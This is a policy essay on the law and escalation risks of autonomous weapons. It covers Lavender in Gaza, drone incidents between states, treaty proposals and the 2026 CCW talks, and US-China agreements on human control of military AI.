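Campaigners often mention Gaza in discussions of autonomous weapons. The best-known system there, Israel's Lavender, supports targeting decisions but does not carry out attacks. In April 2024 *+972 Magazine*, whose findings the *Guardian* also published, reported that Lavender had rated how likely individual people in Gaza were to belong to armed groups. Officers then approved the targets and aircraft bombed them, often at home.

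The report relied on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They said that the system had at one stage listed as many as 37,000 people, and that the army knew from a sample that about 10 percent of the system's identifications were wrong. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to check that the person was a man.

The Israeli military rejected this description. According to Hindustan Times, the military told the *Guardian* that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. Outsiders can count the dead and sometimes identify them, but because they cannot examine the software, the approval records or the list, they usually cannot tell whether Lavender proposed a particular target or how long anyone spent checking it.

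If the officers' account is accurate, human approval did little to protect people whom the software had misidentified. Suppose a fighter gave his phone to a relative, and Lavender listed the relative because of the phone's history. Checking that the target was male would catch the mistake if the relative was his wife, but not if it was his brother. An error rate of 10 percent in a list of 37,000 would mean about 3,700 wrong names, though the army did not attack everyone on the list.

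The legal worry is therefore the same as with an autonomous weapon. An officer who approves a name in 20 seconds may have neither verified the target nor weighed the expected deaths of the target's family and neighbours. The attack is formally semi-autonomous, but its lawfulness depends on the software's classification of the target as a fighter, as it would if the software had released the bomb. A short check could still be adequate if other officers had already examined the same evidence carefully, which is one reason the approval records matter.

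Blame is easier to assign here than in the case of the colonel whose well-tested drone destroyed a bus, because she had no warning of the fault. An officer who knows that one name in ten is wrong and still approves names after a token check comes much closer to recklessness, though a prosecutor would still have to prove what that officer knew.

### Less certain reports

In May 2021 the Israeli military also used a swarm of small drones to look for Hamas fighters in Gaza. *New Scientist* called it the first AI-guided drone swarm in combat. AI can divide up a swarm's search while soldiers select every target, but the public accounts do not establish whether this swarm worked that way.

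In September 2025 a drone hit a mosque in the besieged Sudanese city of El Fasher and killed more than 70 people. Witnesses and satellite pictures could establish the time, place and damage, but not whether someone had watched the mosque through the drone's camera, typed in its coordinates or sent the drone to find a target on its own. General claims that autonomous weapons are in use in Sudan need evidence that drones there find their own targets. The death toll does not provide it, because remote-controlled drones can kill just as many people.

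### Uncrewed aircraft between rival states

These attacks provide little evidence about crisis stability, because the wars had already begun. The closest evidence comes from incidents in which states that were not openly at war lost, hit or shot down uncrewed aircraft.

On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down a US Navy Global Hawk, an unarmed surveillance drone with the wingspan of an airliner, near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran said the drone had entered its airspace, which the United States denied. President Trump approved air strikes in response but called them off about a day after the shootdown. He wrote that an adviser had told him the strikes would kill about 150 people, which he called disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed drone. He also said that having someone on board would have made a big difference. The United States imposed new sanctions instead, and American news organisations reported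 that it had carried out a cyberattack on Iranian military computers.

This fits the wargames in which American officers responded more mildly to losing a drone than to losing a crew. But the same incident also supports the worry that states shoot at drones more readily than at crewed aircraft. An Iranian general said that Iran had chosen not to attack an American patrol aircraft flying nearby with 35 people aboard. If he was telling the truth, the absence of a crew made the shootdown more likely and the retaliation weaker.

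Six months later, a rocket attack in Iraq killed an American contractor. The United States bombed the militia it blamed, protesters attacked the US embassy in Baghdad, and a week after the contractor's death the United States killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. The embassy attack complicates any comparison with the US response six months earlier, but the two responses are consistent with the idea that deaths make restraint harder.

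Trump also had time to change his mind, about a day. If an armed drone programmed to return fire automatically had been escorting the Global Hawk, it could have destroyed the Iranian missile battery and killed its crew before anyone in Washington knew about the first shot.

The second incident was a collision. On 14 March 2023 two Russian fighter jets intercepted an American MQ-9 Reaper, a remote-controlled drone, over the Black Sea. According to the United States, the jets repeatedly dumped fuel on the drone and one hit its propeller, which forced the operators to bring it down in the sea. Russia denied any contact and said the drone had crashed after a sharp manoeuvre. The United States summoned the Russian ambassador, and the two countries' defence ministers spoke by telephone the next day. The United States then released video from the drone, Russia gave the pilots awards, and American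 drone flights in the region continued.

The video made Russia's denial hard to believe, so an uncrewed aircraft with its camera running can make an incident easier to explain. The footage could not show whether the pilot had meant to hit the drone, and American commanders said they did not know. The jet had a pilot aboard, so crewed aircraft can also send signals that are hard to read.

In the largest incident, about 20 Russian drones entered Poland during an attack on Ukraine on the night of 9 September 2025. Polish and Dutch fighter jets shot down several of them, and Poland temporarily closed some airports, including Warsaw's main one. Nobody was killed. Poland called for consultations under Article 4 of the NATO treaty, which any member can do when it feels threatened, and two days later NATO announced extra air defences along its eastern border. Russia said it had not planned to hit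 anything in Poland and offered to talk. Belarus said jamming had sent some drones off course. The Polish government maintained that the incursion was deliberate.

Many of the drones were cheap decoys without explosives. As far as anyone has shown, they were following programmed routes rather than choosing targets, so they were not autonomous weapons. But the dispute over their purpose was close to what critics of autonomy fear, because a drone sent across a border deliberately leaves the same radar track as one that crosses because jamming has confused its navigation. Poland could wait and consult its allies because the drones were slow, few of them seemed dangerous, and NATO was not going to lose its ability to fight that night. Poland would have been far less able to wait if a swarm had been approaching the airfields where NATO's jets were parked.

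### No recorded flash war

All three crises ended without a war, but none involved autonomous weapons on both sides, and people took hours or days to decide each government's response. The crises are evidence about uncrewed aircraft and only indirectly about autonomy.

Larger exchanges between states have also been slow enough for people to make decisions between strikes. In April 2024 Iran launched more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel, twelve days after an Israeli strike on its consulate compound in Damascus. The drones took hours to arrive, and Israel struck back five days later. In May 2025 India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons, sent drones at each other during four days of fighting. India used Israeli-made Harops, which are related to the Harpy and can let an operator choose the target. Both governments had time to consider their next step, and they agreed to a ceasefire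 on 10 May.

Machines already fight machines in Ukraine. *AI Is Making Ukraine Anti-Drone Systems Faster, More Accurate and Deadlier* (Low, 2026) reposts a *New York Times* report that Ukraine has destroyed dozens of Russian drones with AI-driven systems. These systems work fast, but they defend a country that is already at war, and a Russian attack drone flying towards a fixed target does not respond by escalating. A flash war would require feedback between the two sides' algorithms, and that feedback is missing here.

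No machine-speed escalation between states is publicly known, but this is weak evidence of safety because rival autonomous forces have not often met in a crisis. Even if they had met three times, with a one in five chance of an unwanted battle each time, there would be a 51 percent chance that no such battle occurred. They may never have met, in which case the lack of escalation is no evidence of how large the danger is.

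The armed forces that the theory mainly concerns are still acquiring these weapons. According to Hindustan Times, Chinese state television showed a swarm of more than 200 drones in January 2026 and said one soldier controlled it, a claim that nobody has independently verified. The US Air Force wants more than 150 uncrewed jets to fly alongside its fighters by the end of the decade. By late September 2026, it had received two at its base in Nevada, and it described them as semi-autonomous.

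## Remedies for the law-of-war concerns

Most proposals to protect civilians from autonomous weapons require "meaningful human control." This requirement is meant to distinguish a decision by a drone pilot who looks at a vehicle and marks it on a screen from one by an officer who approves a name after 20 seconds without seeing the target. The phrase is too vague to help a commander until someone breaks it into specific conditions she can check before launching a weapon.

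### What a commander could check

The commander needs to know how the weapon recognises its targets and when it tends to fail. She doesn't have to read the code, but she should know if the software mistakes farm tools for rifles at dusk. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, told the CCW experts in March that users' "functional understanding" of a system is a key part of meaningful human control.

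She also needs to know who is in the area. She can then limit the kinds of target the weapon may attack, how far and how long it may search, and how many attacks it may make. Someone should also be able to stop the weapon. The Red Cross recommended limits like these in 2021.

Weapon B, the small munition that hunts people in a besieged city, is a hard case. Suppose tests show that its software recognises 95 percent of fighters and mislabels 1 percent of civilians as fighters. In a district where it scans 20 fighters and 2,000 civilians, it would pick out 19 fighters and 20 civilians, so more than half of its targets would be civilians. Over a trench that holds only 20 fighters, the same software would pick out no civilians. The test results alone therefore do not give a commander enough information to use B in the city.

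Each munition explodes once, so she can cap the number of attacks by limiting how many she launches. If she launches ten and each finds a target, about five will attack civilians. A shorter search makes a munition less likely to find anyone, but anyone it does attack is just as likely to be a civilian. Limits on area and time therefore help most when she uses them to confine the search to a place where she knows there are few civilians.

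She could tell B to attack only people with rifles, but the villager shooting at looters would still be a target. She could restrict B to armoured vehicles, but then it would no longer be an anti-personnel weapon.

An operator can stop B only if there is enough time. If B dives three seconds after choosing someone, and the operator needs eight seconds to study the picture and send an abort command, the command will arrive too late. Programmers could make B circle for 15 seconds before diving. One operator could then check one target, but not three that different munitions had chosen at the same moment. Buildings and jamming may also cut the link. B could abandon its attack whenever that happens, but an enemy with a jammer could then disable every munition, and resistance to jamming is one of the main reasons for wanting autonomy.

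B therefore fails the requirement for meaningful human control in the besieged city unless a person approves each target, which would make it a semi-autonomous weapon. People have more control over the radar-hunting munition on a short search over fields that the commander's own drones are watching, even without a radio link. Meaningful control thus depends on how people use a weapon as well as on its design, so the requirement is hard to turn into a list of banned machines.

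### What the main proposals would ban

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and most campaigners want a two-tier treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. The ICRC would ban weapons with unpredictable effects and weapons that target people. It set out its latest position in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026).

The proposed ban on targeting people covers any autonomous weapon set off by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person. The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines uses the same words. The ban also covers weapons whose stored description of a target represents a person, so it would include B even if B looked for rifles and uniforms instead of bodies.

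The obvious objection to a general rule against these weapons is that an army could use them lawfully in a trench with no civilians in it. In the working paper, the ICRC replies that it can hardly imagine realistic combat in which they would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks, because soldiers may be wounded or trying to surrender. In Ukraine, soldiers have surrendered to drones whose pilots saw their gestures and led them away. The ICRC also fears that police forces would adopt the weapons and that armed groups would acquire them. These are reasons for a general rule even if some uses would be lawful, much as a country may ban a dangerous drug that a careful doctor could use safely. But they won't persuade someone who thinks an army can confine the weapons to trenches.

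For attacks on objects, the ICRC would restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become military objectives only through their use, location or purpose. A bus, for example, may be a lawful target while it carries soldiers but a civilian object again an hour later, when the weapon finds it. A tank remains a military objective wherever it goes. The restriction would therefore make distinction much easier. But a tank can still stop beside a school, so a treaty would also need to limit where and for how long the weapons operate, to help commanders judge proportionality.

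Stop Killer Robots also wants to ban weapons that target people and those that people cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict other autonomous weapons. The second ban differs slightly from the Red Cross's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons. For example, a torpedo that nobody can recall after launch is predictable if it behaves as it did in tests, but whether people meaningfully control it depends on whether the limits they set before launch are enough.

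Human Rights Watch complained in its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) that the draft then under discussion required users to keep control but did not clearly prohibit weapons that make control impossible. A duty on users applies only when someone uses the weapon, whereas a prohibition could stop an army from buying it.

Russia and the United States prefer to rely on existing law, which each state applies to its own weapons. The proposals would treat some of the weapons discussed so far as follows.

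| Weapon or system | Red Cross's two tiers | Campaigners' treaty | Existing law |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, which hunts people in a city | Bans it | Bans it | Allows it if its owner judges that it can comply with the laws of war |
| Munition that hunts military radars | Allows it within limits on area and time | Allows it under meaningful human control | Leaves the limits to the commander |
| Drone that looks for a fuel tank at a petrol station | Bans this use, since the tank is not military by nature | Restricts it | Allows the attack only if the station has become a military objective |
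| Ship's gun that shoots down missiles | Allows it | Allows it under human control | Allows it |
| Software that lists people for officers to approve | Does not cover it | Does not cover it | Holds officers to their usual duties |

The proposals disagree most about B and hardly at all about the ship's gun. None of the treaty proposals would do much about a system like Lavender, although it may raise the same legal worry as B. A rule on autonomous weapons could even encourage an army to have officers hastily approve long lists of targets, because the attacks would then count as semi-autonomous and the rule wouldn't cover them.

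### Reviews of new weapons

Relying on existing law still involves reviewing whether new weapons are lawful. Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires any member that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol, but its armed forces carry out such reviews as a matter of policy.

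Lawyers reviewing B would check whether a treaty already bans it and whether users can aim it at a lawful target in the expected conditions. They might approve it for trenches but forbid it in cities. A review can also use test data that a government would never show to other countries, and it can happen before the weapon has hurt anyone.

The lawyers would need many tests, however. If B makes no mistakes in 300 independent tests, they can be 95 percent confident only that it errs less than about 1 percent of the time. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, they would need roughly 3,000 tests without a mistake. An update that changes how the software recognises people could outdate those results, and drone makers in a war may update their software every few weeks. The test sites must also resemble the places where the army will use B, since B could make no mistakes on an empty training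 ground and still make them on a crowded street.

Each state also judges its own weapons and need not publish its findings, so two careful states could reach opposite conclusions about B without either knowing it. According to a United Nations transcript from September 2026, when the CCW experts were finishing their text, Türkiye, which has not joined the protocol, recorded its understanding that each state would conduct legal reviews under its own obligations.

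A review also approves a type of weapon, not a particular attack, so it is much more useful for catching bad designs than for preventing bad deployments. Even if lawyers correctly concluded that soldiers can use the radar-hunting munition lawfully, a commander could still send it on an hour-long search over an area she knows little about.

### The American directive

The Pentagon's directive 3000.09 goes further than a legal review by requiring that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that this calls for broad human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but does not require a person to control it by hand.

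Some of the directive's requirements resemble the commander's checks. The armed forces must test the weapon under realistic conditions. The weapon must complete its attacks within the period and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop attacking or request further instructions. Operators must have training and controls that let them understand what the weapon is doing.

B targets people, so it would not qualify for the exemption for supervised defences and would need approval from senior officials. They could approve it, and the deputy secretary of defence can waive their review if the military need is urgent. The directive therefore makes B harder to adopt but does not prohibit it.

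The Pentagon published no replacement in 2025, and the update that the president ordered in June 2026 had not appeared by the end of September. A government can relax its own policy when the policy becomes inconvenient, but the Pentagon can adopt and enforce such a policy without waiting for Russia to agree.

### The text of September 2026

On the night of 4 September 2026, the 128 members of the CCW agreed on a set of elements for a possible instrument. The text is not binding and doesn't settle what kind of instrument it could become.

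Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who led the expert group, summarised the elements at a preparatory meeting the following week. According to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, they include:

- a description of lethal autonomous weapons
- a confirmation that international humanitarian law applies to them, with related prohibitions and regulations
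- a requirement of control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law that applies in armed conflict
- measures to reduce risks throughout a weapon's life
- measures on responsibility and accountability

The description is fairly hard to evade. In den Bosch stated for the record that it depends on what a system can do, and that the group had considered but not adopted proposals to base it on the system's purpose or primary function. A manufacturer therefore could not avoid it by labelling a weapon as designed for another purpose.

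He also clarified the phrase "specific group of targets", whose American counterpart is ambiguous. According to a United Nations transcript of the 4 September session, he takes the phrase to mean a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation, rather than a category from which the machine picks its own targets. So a swarm that attacks ten tanks the commander has identified would probably fall outside the description, while one that searches for any tank would fall within it. Some doubt remains about a swarm that loses track of the ten tanks and finds two others nearby.

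The text lost much of its detail as countries reached agreement. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and some others insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The final version no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, or to design, development and ethical considerations. It also covers only international humanitarian law, rather than all international law. The Red Cross's restriction to military objectives by nature was in the December 2025 draft but had already been removed by August, when the Red Cross was asking governments to restore it.

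One change to the draft directly concerns what a commander knows. On 3 September, In den Bosch told delegates that understanding was difficult to ensure, so the draft would require only that a matter "can be understood" (United Nations transcript, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). His later summary refers to a requirement that people be able to understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. On a narrow reading, B could meet this requirement if its engineers understood it, even if the officer launching it did not. The separate requirement of control and human judgement might rule this out, depending on how states interpret it.

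In den Bosch removed another paragraph because neither "shall" nor "should" was acceptable. Some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounded like treaty language, and he thought "should" might weaken duties that states already had. He suggested that states might return to the paragraph in later negotiations. Austria regretted the loss because the paragraph had dealt with manufacturing, among other things.

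Governments also interpreted the remaining text differently. Türkiye said that the references to control and human judgement set no legal standard beyond existing law and did not require constant direct control of a weapon. It accepted the text as a technical reference but opposed using it as a step towards a binding treaty. Austria thought the same text should be the basis for negotiating such a treaty. Their consensus on the wording therefore doesn't show that governments would restrict B in the same way.

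### One vote and one conference

Support for a treaty is much broader in forums where countries vote. In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament. Anews reports that the Red Cross described it as a call to negotiate an instrument. A more cautious resolution received 156 votes in 2025, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). In it, the General Assembly asked the CCW's members to finish their elements "with a view to future negotiations". Neither resolution obliges any state to accept new limits on weapons.

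The CCW's review conference opened on 16 November 2026 and ended early on 21 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations on binding rules, and campaigners wanted a one-year deadline. More than 95 countries expressed support for a treaty, but CCW decisions require consensus, so a few countries could block the proposal.

Conference president Julien Thoni told reporters that some delegations refused to include the word "negotiate" in the mandate, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts will instead "develop" an instrument in 2027 and 2028. An Associated Press report, WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, gives the word as "elaborate". The verb matters because negotiating an instrument would have suggested that governments intended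 to be bound by it.

The experts are to recommend the instrument's legal form in 2028. They could propose a new protocol to the CCW, like those on mines and blinding lasers, or an instrument that is only politically binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible, while the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

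Even a protocol would bind only the states that joined it, so the consensus rule lets a government weaken the protocol's wording and then decline to join.

### Why governments disagree

Russia argued in September that international law already applies fully to weapons that use AI, and said it saw no convincing reason for additional restrictions or prohibitions. It also claimed that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm that the laws of war are meant to limit. It agreed that human control is important but wanted each state to decide what form that control should take.

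Existing law applies, as supporters of a treaty accept. But states disagree about what it requires, such as whether an autonomous attack begins at launch or when the weapon dives at its target. Letting each state choose its own form of control would not resolve that disagreement. As for the second claim, some autonomous weapons may well be more accurate than the weapons they replace. This is a reason not to ban them all, but limiting how long they may search a city would not make them less accurate.

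The United States also favours national guidelines over binding international rules and sought flexibility in how people exercise judgement, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. In March 2026 its delegation opposed the term "human control" and reportedly suggested "good faith human judgment and care" instead. The same attack could meet one standard and fail the other. A commander who honestly weighs the risks before launching B without a radio link has exercised judgement in good faith, but she has very little control over whom B attacks an hour later.

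The American wording suits some legitimate weapons better. The crew of a ship under missile attack cannot control each shot, but they can judge when to switch on the defences. A treaty could accommodate such defences by treating limits set in advance as a form of control. Washington may also favour flexible wording to keep its options open while rivals build similar weapons. American critics of a treaty have long argued that the states most likely to misuse autonomous weapons would ignore it.

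Israel also opposed the push for binding rules in November, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters. China was less explicit in September, when it supported continuing to develop rules within the CCW and asked for a mandate that everyone could accept.

Austria argued that common rules would prevent a "myriad of national approaches" that could undermine international law. It thought another round of discussion would not resolve anything the experts had failed to resolve in their last week. Before the conference, Carolyn Horn of Amnesty International said in a joint statement with Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots that governments should act before these weapons become entrenched in military practice. This worry is reasonable because an army that has trained thousands of soldiers around a weapon will probably resist giving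 it up. It is a reason not to wait until 2028, though it doesn't show which weapons a treaty should ban.

### A supplier's refusal

Companies, as well as governments, can restrict a weapon. In February 2026 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic, an American AI company, to relax its terms for military use of its Claude models. Anthropic would not allow the models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or for fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current AI models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, but accepted that such weapons might one day be important for national defence.

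This applies the argument that machines cannot yet comply with the laws of war to a company's own product. It is narrower than Heyns's objection, which would remain even if the models became perfectly reliable. A supplier is well placed to make this argument because it may know about failures that a buyer has not discovered.

But a supplier can withhold only its own products. Anthropic's rival OpenAI soon reached an agreement with the Pentagon. Under the reported terms, OpenAI's models would not independently direct autonomous weapons where human control was required. This limit depends on when American law or policy requires human control, and directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each attack. The US military also continued to use Claude in its war with Iran, although that does not show that it used the model in an autonomous weapon.

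Many autonomous weapons don't need a large language model. The drone that struck Zaporizhzhia carried a computer that anyone could buy for a few hundred dollars. Supplier restrictions could therefore delay some uses of the most advanced AI, but they would do little to limit small munitions that rely on simpler image-recognition software.

### Protecting civilians whatever the enemy does

Under the 1977 protocol, an enemy's violations do not release a state from its duties to protect civilians, who keep their right to protection even if the army defending them has committed crimes. Where civilians are concerned, the laws of war therefore already reject a common objection to all these rules, that an army would be foolish to accept limits its enemy ignores.

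The limits can also work when only one side adopts them. Suppose two armies are fighting over a city, and each would kill 50 civilians with unrestricted munitions or 10 if it approved every target. Each army would save 40 people by limiting its own weapons, whatever the other army did. A navy that makes its patrol boats slower to fire can't be as sure of preventing a war, because that also depends on the other side's boats.

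A state can enforce a limit of this kind on its own forces through its lawyers, commanders and courts, without inspecting the enemy's software. This makes national reviews and directives worthwhile even without a treaty. It also supports the proposal to negotiate at the UN General Assembly if Russia or another country keeps blocking the CCW. A treaty without the largest military powers would leave many of the most worrying weapons unrestricted, but it would still protect civilians from its members' weapons.

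The example leaves out the military disadvantages. An army that approves every target may lose more drones to jamming, and more of its own soldiers if those drones fail. An enemy could also exploit a published limit. If it knew that a munition would abort its attack within 300 metres of a school, it might put its radar on school grounds. Using civilians as a shield is a war crime, but an enemy that already ignores the rules may do it anyway.

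These disadvantages can persuade governments to leave a treaty even though it doesn't depend on reciprocity. Governments negotiated the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines outside the CCW, and more than 160 joined, but Russia, China and the United States did not. In 2025, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave, citing the threat from Russia, although mines were no less dangerous to their civilians than before.

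## Remedies for the escalation concerns, and whether one treaty can serve both

No government can make a crisis safe on its own, because much of the danger comes from two forces reacting to each other. The usual remedy is a confidence-building measure, a step such as notification, a hotline or agreed conduct that lowers the risk of misreading a rival. Horowitz takes four common kinds from the scholar Marie-France Desjardins:

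- sharing information and staying in contact
- allowing inspections and observers
- "rules of the road" for military operations
- limits on forces' readiness and operations

These measures demand less than arms control, because rivals don't have to like each other or give up any weapons, as long as both want to avoid an accidental war. Klare (2023), in *Assessing the Dangers*, thinks no single approach is enough and recommends a mixture ranging from unofficial talks and unilateral steps to formal agreements.

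### Distance and rules for encounters

Keeping rival autonomous weapons apart is the most direct way to give governments time to check an alarm. A drone that flies at 50 metres a second covers one kilometre in 20 seconds but needs 10 minutes to cover 30 kilometres. If two navies kept their armed drones 30 kilometres apart, an officer who saw a drone enter the gap would have time to call a superior and ask the other navy what it was doing. Altmann and Sauer consider an agreement among the leading military powers to limit or even rule out encounters between autonomous weapons, especially swarms. Horowitz and Scharre proposed in 2021 that countries declare some areas off limits to autonomous weapons.

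Distance helps much less against missiles. A missile that flies at 300 metres a second covers 30 kilometres in 100 seconds. Ten minutes of warning would require a buffer of 180 kilometres, and the Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest. A buffer there could slow a clash between drones, but it would leave little time to react to missiles launched from either shore.

Each side could check such a rule with radar and satellites, which show where the other's boats are but not which ones are autonomous. The rule would therefore have to cover every uncrewed boat, including remote-controlled ones. It would also be hard to negotiate in a disputed strait, where any line between the two forces might look like a border.

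Where rivals cannot stay apart, rules for encounters could prevent some runaway reactions between their algorithms. For example, the two navies whose boats reacted to each other's targeting radar could agree not to point it at each other's vessels in peacetime. This would prevent their fight without requiring either navy to reveal its software. But a rule like this works only against a reaction that somebody has foreseen.

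### An autonomous incidents agreement

During the 1960s, American and Soviet ships and aircraft often harassed each other at sea, and ships sometimes collided. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 required the two navies to keep their ships clear of each other and forbade them to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at passing ships. Officers from both sides met every year to discuss what had gone wrong. Horowitz thinks the agreement reduced the risk of accidental conflict, but only slightly.

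He suggests a similar agreement for autonomous weapons, under which countries would share information about them, especially those they have deployed. The owner of Weapon A, the patrol boat in the disputed strait, might tell its neighbour which boats can change course without orders, where they patrol, and whom to call if one acts unexpectedly. If a boat then turned sharply towards a destroyer, the destroyer's captain would know that software might have caused the turn. Sharing this information would make signals easier to interpret, but it would not slow the weapons down.

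Horowitz expects such an agreement to work best in peacetime, since countries at war want to confuse each other. Even in peacetime, sharing information is risky. If the owner disclosed that A never fires first, the neighbour could safely surround it. A country might also learn from its rival's disclosures how to make its own weapons more reliable, and therefore more effective. Horowitz worries that this will make the United States especially cautious with China.

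Horowitz thinks the easiest information to share would be the software equivalent of permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. These make a weapon safer without making it more powerful. He acknowledges that it is unclear how this could work for AI. Software that is better at telling warships from ferries would make ferries safer, but it would also make the weapon more effective against warships.

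### Hotlines and explanations

A hotline may keep a 20-second battle from becoming a war, though it cannot stop the battle itself. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. If an autonomous boat sank a destroyer by mistake, the government that deployed it could use a hotline to say that nobody had ordered the attack.

The other government would need a reason to believe this. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that countries usually resolve misunderstandings by exchanging evidence until they agree on an explanation. AI systems can fail in ways that are hard to explain, and their owner cannot guarantee that the failure won't happen again. Ordering every boat of the same type back to port would be more convincing, because the other side could see it happen and a government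 that had fired on purpose would be less willing to do it.

A hotline also depends on both governments being willing to answer it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, the Pentagon asked for a call with China's defence minister, and China declined. Although nobody had died, the two governments did not talk at the moment when a hotline is most useful.

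### Protecting nuclear forces

Altmann and Sauer mention a rule, meant to reassure nuclear powers, that would bar autonomous weapons from attacking nuclear weapons. They doubt that any country with autonomous weapons would accept the loss of military capability from this rule and limits on encounters.

Putting early-warning and communications links off limits would also raise practical problems. Klare notes that the major powers use the same links for their nuclear and conventional forces, because it is cheaper and more convenient. A government would have to tell its rival where these links are. The rival might use that information as a target list, or complain that the rule also protected ordinary tanks and aircraft that depend on the same links.

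Enemies have sometimes exchanged information like this. India and Pakistan promised in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they swap lists of them every January. But the lists cover sites such as reactors and fuel plants rather than missiles. A rule limited to autonomous weapons would also allow attacks on nuclear forces with crewed aircraft or remote-controlled drones, which could cause the same fear. Barring all conventional attacks on nuclear forces would make more sense, although it would be even harder to negotiate.

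Human control of nuclear launch addresses a different danger, that a false alarm will lead straight to a nuclear strike. Under Horowitz's proposal, countries could use AI to detect missile launches or follow a rival's forces, but a person would have to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. This would rule out "dead hand" systems that launch without a human decision. The proposal would not help if the person trusted a false warning from the software, and it would not apply to the patrol boat.

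### What governments have agreed

Governments have gone furthest on nuclear launch. According to Horowitz, the United States, Britain, France and China have all said they will not integrate AI into key decisions about nuclear weapons. In November 2024, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. Horowitz does not list Russia, and the Biden-Xi statement provided no way to verify compliance.

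For conventional weapons, the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy in February 2023. The declaration, which is not legally binding, calls on governments to test their systems, train the people who use them, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. By Horowitz's count, sixty countries have endorsed it, but Russia and China have not. These steps should make accidents less likely, but they include no rules for encounters between rivals' weapons. The first version also called for human control of nuclear weapons, but a revision in November 2023 removed that provision.

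In September 2026, Xi visited Washington, and the two governments announced a new dialogue on AI and, in the White House's wording, "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, ChinaTechNews, 2026). "SI" stands for super intelligence, President Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese version referred to "AI incidents". The dialogue was due to meet by November, according to Berkowitz (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). That month, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue had begun and the two countries were establishing the channel, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026).

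The channel may not be much use for autonomous weapons. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) describes it as covering serious incidents involving each country's models, which fits a cyberattack by an advanced AI system better than a patrol boat that has misread a radar signal. The channel may also lack information to share. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, object that AI companies in both countries do not provide the information it would need, and that no US federal law specifically requires them to report safety incidents. A navy, by contrast, knows when its own boats fail but has good reasons to keep this secret.

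Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent then told CNBC that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. Neither side has explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

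The word "major" could exclude the case that worries critics most, because one shot from A is hardly a major military operation but could start a war. The agreement might also allow a president to approve an operation in which hundreds of autonomous boats choose their own targets, since a human was involved at the start. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on what machines recommend.

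On the same trip, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin signed a joint declaration that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised to discuss nuclear risks but set no timetable, and Putin said nobody would be forced to comply (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). The declaration contained no pledge on AI; its subjects besides nuclear war were fuel supplies, UN reform and the immunity of state officials (Croucher, *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, 2026).

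### Why both sides have to take part

Suppose two rival navies each decide whether their boats may fire automatically or need a person's approval. The chance of an accidental war in a crisis is 1 percent if both require approval, 2 percent if only one automates, and 4 percent if both do. Each side would lose 100 in a war. A navy that automates alone also gains a military advantage worth 3, and its rival loses 3. Each navy's expected result is as follows.

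| | Rival requires approval | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| Navy requires approval | −1 | −5 |
| Navy automates | +1 | −4 |

Each navy does better by automating, whatever the other does. But if both automate, each gets −4, which is worse than the −1 each would get if both required approval. An agreement could give them the better result, but each would still be tempted to break it, especially if it thought the other was cheating.

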